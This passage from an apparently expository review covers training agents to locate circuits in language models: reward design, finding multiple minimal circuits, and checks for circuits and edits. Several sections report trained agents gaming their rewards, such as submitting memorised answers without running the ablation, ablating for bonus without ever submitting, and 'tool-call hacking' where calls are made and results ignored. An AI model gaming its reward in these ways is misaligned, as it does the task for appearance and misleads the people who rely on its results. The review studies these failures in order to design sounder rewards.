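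| Large bonus for ablating, severe penalty for untested answers | – | 95.8% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Final version, on a new task | 97.7% | 100% | 98.0% | 97.7% |

The first three rows come from 48 test runs each and the last from 256.

### The right answer without the experiment

For the second row, Iqbal kept the same toy model but gave full credit only for a head that the agent had ablated and seen to matter. Submitting the right head without testing it still earned a little credit. The agent submitted the right head in 40 of 48 runs and had not tested it in any of them.

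GRPO compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a tested right answer scores 5, an untested right answer scores 0.5, and ablating without submitting scores 0. If all eight attempts in a group submit the right head untested, they all score 0.5. None beats the average, so the model doesn't change. If one of the eight spends its turns on ablations and never submits, it scores below the average and the model becomes less likely to ablate. The reward of 5 has an effect only if some attempt inspects, ablates the right head and then submits it. An agent that starts out ablating in 6% of runs will rarely do all that, while submitting without testing is rewarded almost every time.

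Because the answer was always head 1.6, the agent could take the shortcut without risking a wrong answer. After enough training, it could have known the answer without looking at the ranking or running an ablation.

### The experiment without an answer

Next, Iqbal removed the reward for untested correct answers, added a large bonus for ablating and severely penalised untested submissions. The agent ablated in 46 of 48 runs but submitted an answer in only one run.

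Again, some invented numbers help. Let ablating earn 1 at once, a tested right answer earn 5 more, and any other answer lose 3. If a fraction p of the agent's submissions are right and tested, submitting changes its total by

5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3

on average. This is negative until p reaches 0.375. An agent used to submitting without a test starts far below that, so it learns to stop submitting before it has learned to test first. It can collect the bonus and do nothing more. By the time it ablates reliably, submitting would pay well, but it now submits in about one attempt in 50. With groups of eight, about six groups in seven contain no submission at all, and GRPO then can't learn what a good one is worth.

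Ablating without submitting is a variant of the inaction that large side-effect penalties produce. It could be harder to notice in a log of tool calls because the agent keeps running ablations. It happened again on a later task, in two runs with different rewards. By the end of both runs, the agent ablated in almost every attempt, but it submitted in 0% of attempts in one run and 1.6% in the other.

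### What produced the 97.7%

That later task has two candidate heads. The one that ranks higher is a decoy, and only ablation reveals which one matters, so copying the ranking no longer works. Iqbal made three changes:

- Once the agent has ablated both candidates, the tool's reply says that it must now submit, and names the head to submit.
- The replies during training by reward use the same short format as the supervised examples. Before this, they had been longer and contained fields the model had never seen.
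- The supervised examples concentrate on the step where the agent kept failing, from the last ablation to the submission.

After 1,536 steps of supervised training, the agent tested and submitted the right head in 243 of 256 runs. After another 300 steps of GRPO, it did so in 250. The improvement could easily be chance, since two equally good agents would differ by at least seven runs more than one time in ten. Iqbal acknowledges that most of the gain came from the supervised examples.

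The first change also makes the result much easier to achieve. The environment compares the two ablations and outputs which head to submit, so the agent never has to interpret the evidence, the step that Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 got wrong. The 97.7% measures whether a small model can follow a four-step procedure. A simple program could do the same task without error by ablating both heads and returning the one with the larger drop.

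The agent failed on harder tasks. When Iqbal randomised which head was responsible, the agent learned to ablate often or to submit often, but never both in the right order. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it solved no runs. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of submitted heads that were right with the share of right heads that it submitted, rose from 0 to 0.006.

IOI would be a problem for this reward even with a better agent. Iqbal hopes a later version will locate the Name Movers, but the head with the largest measured effect was 8.10, an S-Inhibition head. Backup heads compensate when a Name Mover is ablated, so an agent that correctly submitted a Name Mover would probably lose credit for lack of evidence.

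### Paying for the answer, the evidence or both

An agent rewarded only for the right answer learns the easiest way to get it. That's harmless if the easiest way is ablation, as it might be for a new behaviour in an unfamiliar model. It does harm in training, where designers use targets they already know and the agent sees them repeatedly, so recalling an answer can be easier than running ablations. Randomising the targets is the obvious protection, but Circuit Detective failed with randomised targets.

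Rewarding evidence separately teaches the agent to produce evidence even when it doesn't lead to a correct answer. Giving a reward only when a correct answer follows a successful test avoids this, and also avoids rewarding untested answers, but the agent can't learn from the reward until it sometimes completes the whole sequence. Supervised examples can teach it to do this. Another option is to reward evidence at first and shift the reward towards correct answers as the agent improves.

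*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that answer questions by searching the web and other sources to use what they find. Agents rewarded for valid tool calls and right answers often made calls and then ignored the results, which the researchers call tool-call hacking. The new agent has to say at each step whether the last results helped and cite the ones it used. Early in training, its reward depends more on whether its citations support the answer, and later more on whether the answer is correct. On two benchmarks that require facts from several documents, a judge model marked 67% and 78% of its answers correct, compared with 62% and 67% for an agent with the same tools but the usual rewards. Some of the gain may come from first training the agent on example runs by GPT-5, although training on those examples alone produced a much weaker agent.

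Their reward also includes a test that Circuit Detective lacks. They replace the documents an agent has cited with irrelevant text, and reward the agent if it becomes less confident that the results helped. Circuit Detective checks that the agent ablated the head it submitted, but an agent could pick a head from the ranking, ablate it and submit it regardless of the result. To catch this, the designer could sometimes swap the results for two heads. If ablating A lowers the score by 3 and ablating B lowers it by 0.1, the tool would report 0.1 for A and 3 for B, and the agent would earn the reward by submitting B. An agent that memorised the answer or misread the results would fail this test.

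Ma and colleagues left out tools that run code or do calculations, reasoning that their effects are directly visible. Ablation only partly fits that description, because the drop it produces is a plain number but the agent still has to use it.

### Other models trained to explain networks

Most other attempts to train language models for interpretability reward them for descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain learned features, favouring explanations that agree with the features' measured activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to describe a language model's internal activity in English and another to try to reconstruct the activity from the description. The first model gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. *Evaluating and Improving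 Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to one layer of Qwen3-8B and tests whether the descriptions reveal things the model won't report when asked, such as the native language of an essay's author.

Reconstruction rewards only the answer, so it also allows a shortcut. A description may be enough to identify the activity without explaining it, an objection that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes in its title.

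*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (late 2025) is closer to ablation. It describes models trained to predict whether activation patching will change an output. For example, would a model still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France" if some of its activations were replaced with those from "Rome is the capital of"? Untrained models mostly guessed, and all the trained ones did better. Qwen3-8B also predicted its own behaviour better than other models did. A model like this could suggest which ablations an agent should try first, but the agent would still have to run them, because a prediction isn't evidence that a component matters.

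### Nobody charges for the damage

Unlike the contrastive reward in the first version of Khadka's MechRL, none of the rewards in this section subtracts side effects. In Circuit Detective, a head that the whole model depends on would therefore count as well tested.

*SAEScientist-Bench* bases its steering score only on how much more the model writes about the concept, and measures damage to the rest of the output separately. When the concept was property listings, Kimi K3 chose a broad feature that two other agents had rejected. It scored higher on steering, but the share of degenerate output rose from 32.5% to 52.5%.

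Adding a side-effect penalty to Circuit Detective would be simple. The tool could also run each ablation on control text, and the reward could count a head as tested only if the target fell by clearly more than the controls did. Deciding who should write the controls is harder. The agent could think of useful ones, such as text with brackets when the description mentions quotation marks. But an agent that loses reward for side effects would learn to choose controls that its ablations don't affect, so the controls used in the reward have to come from someone else.

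## Finding every set of components that would do

Khadka's pruning agent and Circuit Detective both return one answer per search. If several sets of components can each produce a behaviour, that answer can be correct but still leave out most of them.

Suppose component A finds the right name, and B and C can each write it to the output. The model then still shows the behaviour with only {A, B} left on, with only {A, C}, or with all three. {A, B} and {A, C} are minimal sufficient sets, meaning that each is enough to produce the behaviour but stops being enough if you remove any component. {A, B, C} is sufficient but not minimal, because you can remove either B or C and keep the behaviour.

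Minimal doesn't mean smallest. If {A, B} and {C, D, E} both suffice and no smaller part of either does, both are minimal.

You can also use a complete list of minimal sufficient sets to work out which ablations will break the behaviour, since an ablation has to remove at least one component from every set on the list. In the first example, ablating A is enough, and so is ablating B and C together. Someone who knew only about {A, B} might wrongly expect ablating B alone to break the behaviour.

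In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained agents to list every set of components sufficient for a behaviour. The agent proposes a set and is told only whether the set passed a test of sufficiency.

### Why scoring each proposal alone fails

Tsui and colleagues proved that no reward that scores each proposal by itself can recover all the minimal sets in general. With three or more components, there is always some case with at least two minimal sets where the behaviour that the reward favours doesn't match the list. The proof covers three ways of using such a reward:

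- The agent maximises its average reward. Always proposing one top-scoring set achieves the highest possible average, so the agent gains nothing by proposing a second.
- The agent proposes sets in proportion to their reward. The score for {A, B} is the same whether or not A would have passed alone, because the agent tested only {A, B}. If the score is zero, the agent misses {A, B} in a model that needs both. If it is above zero, the agent goes on proposing {A, B} in a model where A is enough.
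- The agent maximises its chance of passing. Always proposing every component passes every time and locates nothing.

A size penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing, minus 0.1 for each component. Then {A, B} scores 0.8, {C, D, E} scores 0.7 and all five components score 0.5, so the best policy is to propose {A, B} every time. If two sets tie for smallest, the agent may return both, but it gets no extra reward for doing so. Khadka's pruning reward also favours small circuits and has the same limitation.

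### Rewarding what the group would lose

The replacement reward assumes that adding components never hurts. If {A, B} passes, so does every larger set that contains A and B, and one accepted proposal covers them all. The agent makes a group of proposals, and the reward for each accepted one is the coverage that the group would lose without it.

A group's coverage is the probability that a random set contains at least one of the group's accepted proposals, where the set includes each component independently with probability p = 0.7. If the accepted proposals are {A, B} and {A, C}, the random set contains each proposal with probability 0.7² = 0.49. It contains both when it includes A, B and C, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The coverage is therefore 0.49 + 0.49 − 0.343 = 0.637.

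| Proposal | Passes the test | Group's coverage without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | Yes | 0.490 | 0.147 |
| {A, C} | Yes | 0.490 | 0.147 |
| {A, B, C} | Yes | 0.637 | 0 |
| {B, C} | No | 0.637 | 0 |

{A, B, C} earns nothing because the smaller proposals already cover it. If it had been the only accepted proposal, it would have earned 0.343, so an agent that has found nothing better still gets some reward to improve on. Dropping C would then have raised the reward to 0.49. Two copies of {A, B} in one group would also earn nothing, because removing either one would make no difference to the group. The agent therefore does better by looking for sets that its other proposals missed. Computing these rewards takes no extra runs of the model.

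The reward still favours small sets. Removing one unnecessary component multiplies a set's own coverage by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The effect is mild for sets of two or three components, but it compounds with each component removed. If a group contains a circuit of 50 components and a circuit of 60, the smaller one receives at least 35 times as much reward, even if they share no components. For circuits that large, the smallest ones in each group receive nearly all the reward.

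### A test with known answers

Tsui and colleagues first tried the reward on eight logic puzzles small enough to list every answer. Each puzzle has 14 variables and ten clauses of three variables, and a set of variables passes if it contains at least one from every clause. Each puzzle has 16 to 19 minimal passing sets. They trained a separate policy on each puzzle and then let it make 128 proposals. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

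| Method | Minimal sets found | Accepted proposals that were minimal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded for passing | 0% | 0% |
| PPO, with a size penalty | 7% | 100% |
| Two methods that sample in proportion to a penalised reward, at their best settings | 24% each | 7% and 12% |
| Coverage reward | 67% | 76% |

The 7% is about one set per puzzle, as the theorem predicts. Agents trained with the coverage reward found about 12 of 18 sets, or 67%, with p set to 0.7. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share found from 55% to 87%. The researchers chose 0.7 before they tried other values, so they didn't select the 67% as the best of several results.

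This is good evidence that the reward does what its designers intended, but not that anyone should train an agent for such puzzles. Training used 57,600 tests per puzzle, and 14 variables have only 16,384 possible sets, so testing every set would have taken fewer tests and found all the ones that pass. An untrained search would also do well. It would start with all 14 variables, try deleting each in a random order, and keep a deletion if the remaining set still passes. This takes 14 tests and always ends at a minimal set. With as many tests as training used, the search could be repeated more than 4,000 times, which would find any given minimal set with a probability of at least 98%.

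Tsui and colleagues argue that training is worthwhile when tests are expensive and one policy can serve many related cases. Their trials on unseen cases concern chemical reactions. In the main trial, which used partly simulated data, the policy had to find the minimal sets of reaction conditions to change for a high yield. Given 32 attempts per pair of starting materials, it found 48% of these sets on pairs it had not trained on. But by the paper's own check, a fixed list of the 32 most common answers from the training pairs would have found 63%. Making that list requires knowing the training answers, which the policy never saw, but the comparison still suggests that much of what the policy carried over to new pairs was knowledge of which answers are common. Results were more encouraging in an earlier trial with fully simulated data, where the policy found 83% of the minimal sets on unseen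 pairs and a version trained without any description of the starting materials found 38%.

### Nine circuits per exam subject

The language-model experiment used Qwen3-1.7B, whose 448 attention heads and 28 MLP layers gave the agent 476 components to choose from. Each behaviour was answering multiple-choice questions in one of ten subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The test for each subject used 12 questions and replaced the value of every component outside the proposed set with its value on a different question. The set passed if the KL divergence from the full model's output stayed below 20% of the divergence with every component replaced.

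One policy handled all ten subjects. It received each component's attribution score for the subject, started with every component switched on, and removed or restored one at a time. After training, it made 128 proposals per subject. On average, 8.9 of these were distinct circuits that passed the test but failed it if any single component was removed.

The researchers then scored the circuits on 24 new questions per subject, on a scale where 1 means matching the full model and 0 means doing no better than replacing every component. The agent's circuits averaged 0.38. A greedy search modelled on ACDC scored slightly higher, at 0.42, but it returns only one circuit per subject, while the agent returns more. None of the other methods, including attribution scores and a mask learned by gradient descent, scored above 0.15 with a similar number of components.

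Both scores are also far below the 0.8 pass mark for the original 12 questions. On the new questions, the agent's circuits chose the right answer 21% of the time, compared with 64% for the full model and 25% for guessing. The circuits are sufficient for the original 12 questions, but not for astronomy or marketing as a whole. Some of the nine circuits per subject may differ only because each fits those 12 questions in a different way.

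A pass mark alone can also create many minimal sets. Suppose ten components each supply a tenth of a behaviour and the test requires 80% of it. Any eight components are then just enough to pass, so there are 45 minimal sets. The model has one mechanism spread evenly over ten components, so it would be misleading to say it has 45.

For one subject, the agent found 14 circuits with a median size of 55 components. Together they use 189 components, only 7 of which appear in every circuit. For two other subjects, 15 of 230 and 10 of 136 components appear in every circuit. Someone who ran a single search and found one circuit couldn't tell which of its components the others share. Finding more circuits can shrink the shared group but not enlarge it, so 7, 15 and 10 are upper limits on the number of indispensable components.

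The agent may save some computation here. Training took 480 tests per subject. The 128 proposals and the single deletions needed to check nine circuits bring the total to at least 1,100. One greedy pass takes 476 tests, so nine passes in different orders would take about 4,300. But Tsui and colleagues did not compare the methods using equal amounts of computation. Every subject in the test was also used in training, so nobody knows whether the policy would work on a new one.

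They also searched Qwen3-8B, which has 1,188 components, for 24 simpler behaviours in four families: knowledge, arithmetic, grammar and time. They searched for each family's components first, then searched within those for the components of each behaviour. After the agent proposed circuits, a greedy step deleted the components each one didn't need, so the final circuits are only partly the result of the policy. Combining the circuits found for a behaviour gave sets of, for example, 36, 63 and 81 components. When only the components in such a set ran normally, the model preferred the right answer 86% of the time on the set's own behaviour and 8% of the time on behaviours from other families. The 8% is far below half because the replaced components carry activity from a prompt whose answer is the wrong option.

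For grammar, the search found nothing, although its tasks included subject-verb agreement, for which Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues had found circuits in other models. The policy made only 240 training proposals at each level of the search, so the empty result probably reflects a weak search. An empty list from an agent like this isn't evidence that no small circuit exists.

### When adding components hurts

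The coverage reward depends on the assumption that adding components to a passing set never makes it fail. This is often false in real models. Tsui and colleagues added random components to circuits that had passed and tested them again. The enlarged circuits failed 83% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B and 56% of the time in Qwen3-8B. Most of the failures in Qwen3-8B were near misses, but the circuits in Qwen3-1.7B got worse as more components were added.

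This isn't surprising, because some components, like the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, lower the logit of the right answer. Others may offset a component that still carries activity from the wrong question, so restoring one without the other does harm.

As a result, the agent earns coverage for many sets that would fail if tested. The reward still discourages duplicates and needlessly large proposals, which may be why it works as well as it does. The larger problem is that a set can seem minimal because no single component can be removed, yet still contain a smaller set that works. Suppose A carries a behaviour alone, B and C each disrupt it, and B and C cancel out. {A, B, C} passes, while {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} all fail. Deleting one component at a time would make {A, B, C} look minimal even though A is enough. Tsui and colleagues checked the nine circuits per subject this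 way, so some of them could contain smaller circuits.

A limit on side effects would violate the assumption by design. If an agent looks for ablations that break the target and leave a control set intact, ablating A might pass, but ablating A along with a layer the whole model needs would fail. An ablation passing would therefore no longer imply that larger ablations containing it also pass. The current reward has no term for side effects, and adding one would take more than a stricter test.

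### Is there one circuit to find?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards for a circuit pick out only one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to each circuit's neurons.

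The 85 circuits include some that contain others, so fewer are minimal. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the sparsest would identify the right explanation, because one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

The number of explanations fell as the small networks learned more tasks at once, at least up to four, which suggests that spare capacity accounts for some of the ambiguity. Language models have far more to learn, but Makou and colleagues conclude from their 75 circuits that the ambiguity persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

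*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 small repeatedly for IOI circuits, penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. The theorem above does not apply here, because a proposal's score depends on what the search has already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96 connections, yet both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one every time. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 connections without the penalty.

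Those 96 shared connections may matter more than one would expect from their number. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. If adding connections never reduced accuracy, no circuit built only from the connections left after either removal could work, so each circuit would have to rely on at least some of the shared connections.

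The test was also lenient. A circuit only had to rank the right name above the other one, with everything outside the circuit set to zero. Stricter tests leave fewer alternatives. With a different search method, edge pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% under a similar goal and by 34% when the circuits had to match the model's full output.

Chen, Jin and colleagues say that their circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, but running each circuit with everything else switched off can't establish that. For example, their smallest circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time with only three connections, from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to head 10.7, and from the head to the output. But head 10.7 is a Negative Name Mover, which makes the right name less likely in the intact model. Without the inputs that steer its attention,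 the head probably attends to every word about equally and so suppresses the repeated name most. The circuit gets the right answer by a route that the full model probably doesn't take.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how many different interventions can change an answer, a question closer to ablation. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Patching 12 selected neurons with their activity from the first step alone usually made the model stop at "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer and in 4 of 13 where it had been more sure, though Yavuz chose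 the cutoff between the two groups after seeing some of the results.

Findings differ on whether different circuits do the same thing internally. Makou and colleagues found that their circuits were interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices that analysts make, reports that its circuits were not.

### What "the components" can mean

When {A, B} and {A, C} are each enough to produce the behaviour, "the components behind the behaviour" could mean A, which is in both sets. It could also mean {A, B}, which is enough on its own, or {A, B, C}, which includes every component that can take part. An agent could correctly return any of these three answers, but a comparison with a hand-made circuit would count two of them as wrong.

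The right set depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. {A, B} is enough for a small working copy of the behaviour. To remove the behaviour, it is best to ablate A if that does little other damage. If the model also relies on A for many other behaviours, ablating B and C together may be better, but an agent that had found only {A, B} could not suggest that.

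An agent's list of sets can't show that a component is indispensable, because the agent may have missed a set that works without it. Ablating the component in the intact model tests this directly and takes a single forward pass.

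## Checking the result and comparing it with hand-made analysis

Suppose an agent has returned 12 attention heads for the behaviour "the model makes verbs agree with their subjects", and the intact model's average logit difference is 3.0. A reviewer can test the list without knowing how the agent found it. The table starts with checks that take only a few forward passes, because a bad list will often fail them. The failing results are invented.

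| Check | What the reviewer does | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablates the 12 heads | The logit difference only falls to 2.6 |
| Sufficiency | Ablates every other head | It falls to 0.4 |
| Random sets | Repeats both tests with 100 random sets of 12 heads | 20 of the random sets do as well as the agent's |
| New prompts | Repeats both tests on sentences the agent never saw | Ablating the 12 heads lowers it by 1.1, not 2.9 |
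| Reworded description | Asks again for "the verb matches its subject" | The new list differs, and each list fails the other's tests |
| Side effects | Ablates the 12 heads and tests abilities that the reward left out | Accuracy on simple sums falls from 60% to 20% |

### What a failure can mean

A list that fails the necessity test may contain the wrong heads, or it may contain the right heads but have backup heads that compensate when they are ablated. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer can ablate the 12 heads and check which other heads become more important, as Gong and colleagues did with the Name Movers.

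If a list passes the necessity test but fails the sufficiency test, it probably covers only part of a longer chain. For example, it might contain the heads that choose the verb but not the ones that find the subject. A logit difference far above 3.0 is also a failure, because the circuit is missing something that normally weakens the preference.

Even a list that passes both checks can contain useless heads. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes several grades of minimality. The weakest requires only one component whose removal breaks the circuit, so a list of one necessary head and 100 useless ones would qualify. Requiring every component to pass that test is better, but the list could still contain a smaller set that works, as with Tsui and colleagues' circuits. Ruling this out requires testing combinations of heads, and there are about 4,100 for 12 heads and far too many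 to test for 50.

### Beating a random set

Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above all 100.

Being more faithful than random sets of connections is an easy test for a circuit to pass. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) made it harder by enlarging the random sets. The published circuits for IOI and greater-than were still significantly more faithful than random sets with 90% of the model's connections. But a random set of that size will seldom contain a whole circuit. For example, the probability that it includes all 68 connections that ACDC kept for greater-than is 0.9⁶⁸, or less than one in a thousand.

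The published circuits did worse on necessity. Ablating one did not always do significantly more damage than ablating a random set of connections of the same size, possibly because a large random set includes connections the whole model needs.

A random-set check does not measure side effects, because it compares only the effect on the target. Suppose a list includes GPT-2 small's first MLP layer, and ablating the list lowers the target by 4.0, while ablating the random sets lowers it by 0.2 on average. The list would pass the check by the same margin whether the loss on ordinary text rose by 0.01 or by 7.

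Also measuring how the random sets affect ordinary text would help only a little. Most small random sets barely affect anything, so they are a poor guide to how much damage an important set of components should do. Circuits for other behaviours are a better comparison. Li and Subramani made this comparison and found that circuits made of heads and MLP layers were hardly specific to their tasks.

### New sentences, new wording and other abilities

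Testing on new prompts shows whether the agent has found components for the behaviour or only for its test sentences. For example, Tsui and colleagues' circuits did much worse on new exam questions than on those used in the search.

To check a reworded description, the reviewer needs a second person to write tests from the new wording without seeing the old tests. The two wordings can lead to different lists of components, which is acceptable if each list works on the tests written for the other wording. The reviewer can't run the full check on either of Khadka's agents, because neither reads a description.

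To check for side effects, the reviewer should test abilities that were not used in training the agent. An agent that loses reward for harming the model's performance on Wikipedia text will learn to preserve that performance, so its score there is a poor guide to damage elsewhere. The tests should cover behaviours similar to the one described as well as distant abilities such as arithmetic.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a score for close neighbours that also suits ablation. Their study changed single facts, such as the country Paris is in, and checked what happened to similar subjects such as Marseille:

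score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

Here p is the probability of the tracked answer, and the denominator is the largest change possible. A score of 1 means the probability did not change. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer for Marseille from 0.8 to 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Some damage is caused by the model rather than the agent. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models using the same data and the same three methods for removing knowledge. With all three methods, models that keep different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were meant to retain. A reviewer should therefore compare an agent's side effects with those of other searches on the same model before attributing them to the agent.

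### The prompts a model gets wrong

Test sets usually leave out prompts on which the model fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) includes them. A circuit that explains how a model chooses a name should also choose the wrong name when the model does.

GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 new IOI prompts. The table shows how often, with mean ablation, a hand-made circuit and three automatic ones made the same choice as the model.

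| Circuit | Size | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-made circuit gave the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. An overall average would hide this, because the circuit agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8% of all the prompts. A rule that always picked the right name would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1%.

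The automatic searches were all designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. Khadka's pruning agent also learns from KL divergence, so its reward probably wouldn't prevent the problem.

Circuits reproduce a model's mistakes less reliably than its right answers, and the rarity of mistakes on IOI doesn't fully explain this. On a set of difficult science questions, a small Gemma-2 model was wrong on 38% of the examples used in the search, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Giving mistakes half the weight in an ACDC search on IOI raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

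The model's mistakes also tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with equally close right answers, several of the gaps on science questions shrank. In one case, the circuit reproduced 46.7% of the right answers and 54.9% of the wrong ones. On those questions, the circuits seem to reproduce close calls poorly whether the model is right or wrong. The gaps on IOI remained.

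The researchers then searched for heads to add to the hand-made IOI circuit, allowing each to run only at chosen token positions. They added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 further prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. With comparable random additions, the circuit reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes, so the choice of heads mattered.

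The larger circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the smaller one had missed, and many of them depended on the object in the sentence. For example, when a prompt ended "gave a bone to", the researchers replaced what the added heads had read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". Replacements like this restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. In 68 of those 107, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs at their original values. In these cases, the object changes what the S-Inhibition heads pass on, and the Name Movers then copy the wrong name.

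Anyone who wants an agent to trace a fault should therefore include the faulty outputs in its tests and score them separately.

### Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

People often look for components because they want to change them. Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps with this. They located facts by causal tracing, which works in three steps:

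1. Add noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle".
2. Restore the output of a few neighbouring MLP layers to what it was without the noise.
3. Record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

They did this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Then they used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers.

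The tracing results barely helped predict which edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME succeeded at almost every layer except the last, even for facts that tracing had located in a different layer. This is likely because an edit can insert a new answer without removing the old one.

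The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Both models fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit at some location is evidence that the behaviour is there. They studied truthful answers in Alpaca-7B, where earlier researchers had picked out 16 of 1,024 attention heads. With the usual edit, those 16 worked far better than random heads. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads were often just as good. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time and found five where the edit worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model. If that sample is typical,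 about 200 of the model's heads would work equally well.

This undermines Barez's assumption that a successful fix shows the agent found the right components. The problem is smaller for ablation, which can't train a new behaviour into a head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that ablating a few located heads can remove a chosen ability. The random-set check is still necessary, and for edits the random sets need the same amount of training as the chosen set.

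Choosing the right location can make an edit last longer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three models of seven to nine billion parameters to change facts about which sport athletes play. Choosing the weights by causal tracing or attribution patching was often no better than editing the whole model. They got better results by editing the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport, which they identified by hand. Those edits held up better when the question was made multiple choice, and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the rest. The edits also had fewer side effects.

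Guo and colleagues think that methods based only on the output tend to select the components that express a fact, and leave the fact intact in earlier layers. An agent rewarded for reducing the logit difference also judges components only by the output, so its list could be correct for the test prompts and still be a poor choice for removing knowledge.

In these studies, nobody knew for certain where the facts were stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by training invented people's personal details into chosen weights of two models. They then applied methods meant to make the models forget those details. They scored each method by the chance that a chosen weight looked more altered than one outside the chosen set, so guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A simple method given the true location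 scored 0.915, and it also leaked the fewest addresses after retraining designed to bring them back.

That is good evidence that a correct location helps, although for phone and licence numbers the best existing method resisted retraining equally well. The low scores are less informative about component searches, because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the chosen weights at random through most of the model. Each head contains roughly the same share of them, so even a perfect search over whole heads would score about 0.5.

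### What a list leaves out

A list of the 26 IOI heads doesn't show that the Duplicate Token heads act early or that the S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues needed this kind of detail to predict that repeating the correct name would cause the model to make errors.

Khadka's pruning agent returns connections between 158 points in GPT-2 small (the heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output). A reader can see which heads feed which others, but somebody still has to work out what each one does. Circuit Detective returns only the head it finds. Most tests of whether agents can explain components have given prompted agents a circuit that was already known.

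Haklay and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits, ranging from 8 to 64 components. The circuits covered IOI in two models, greater-than, acronyms, the colours of objects, and which object is in which box. The agent investigated each component by looking at where heads attend, which words their outputs favour, and what happens after patching, then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 judged the explanations by matching each one to a description from the circuit's original paper.

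Over three runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, and its explanations often matched the published ones. A much simpler baseline, in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in one pass, also often matched them, and neither method was consistently better.

The scoring may underrate the agent because it doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer. In one experiment on IOI, the agent replaced the two people with a company and its client to see whether a head responded only to human names. The baseline couldn't run a test like that, but the agent gets no credit for it if both systems end up with the same description.

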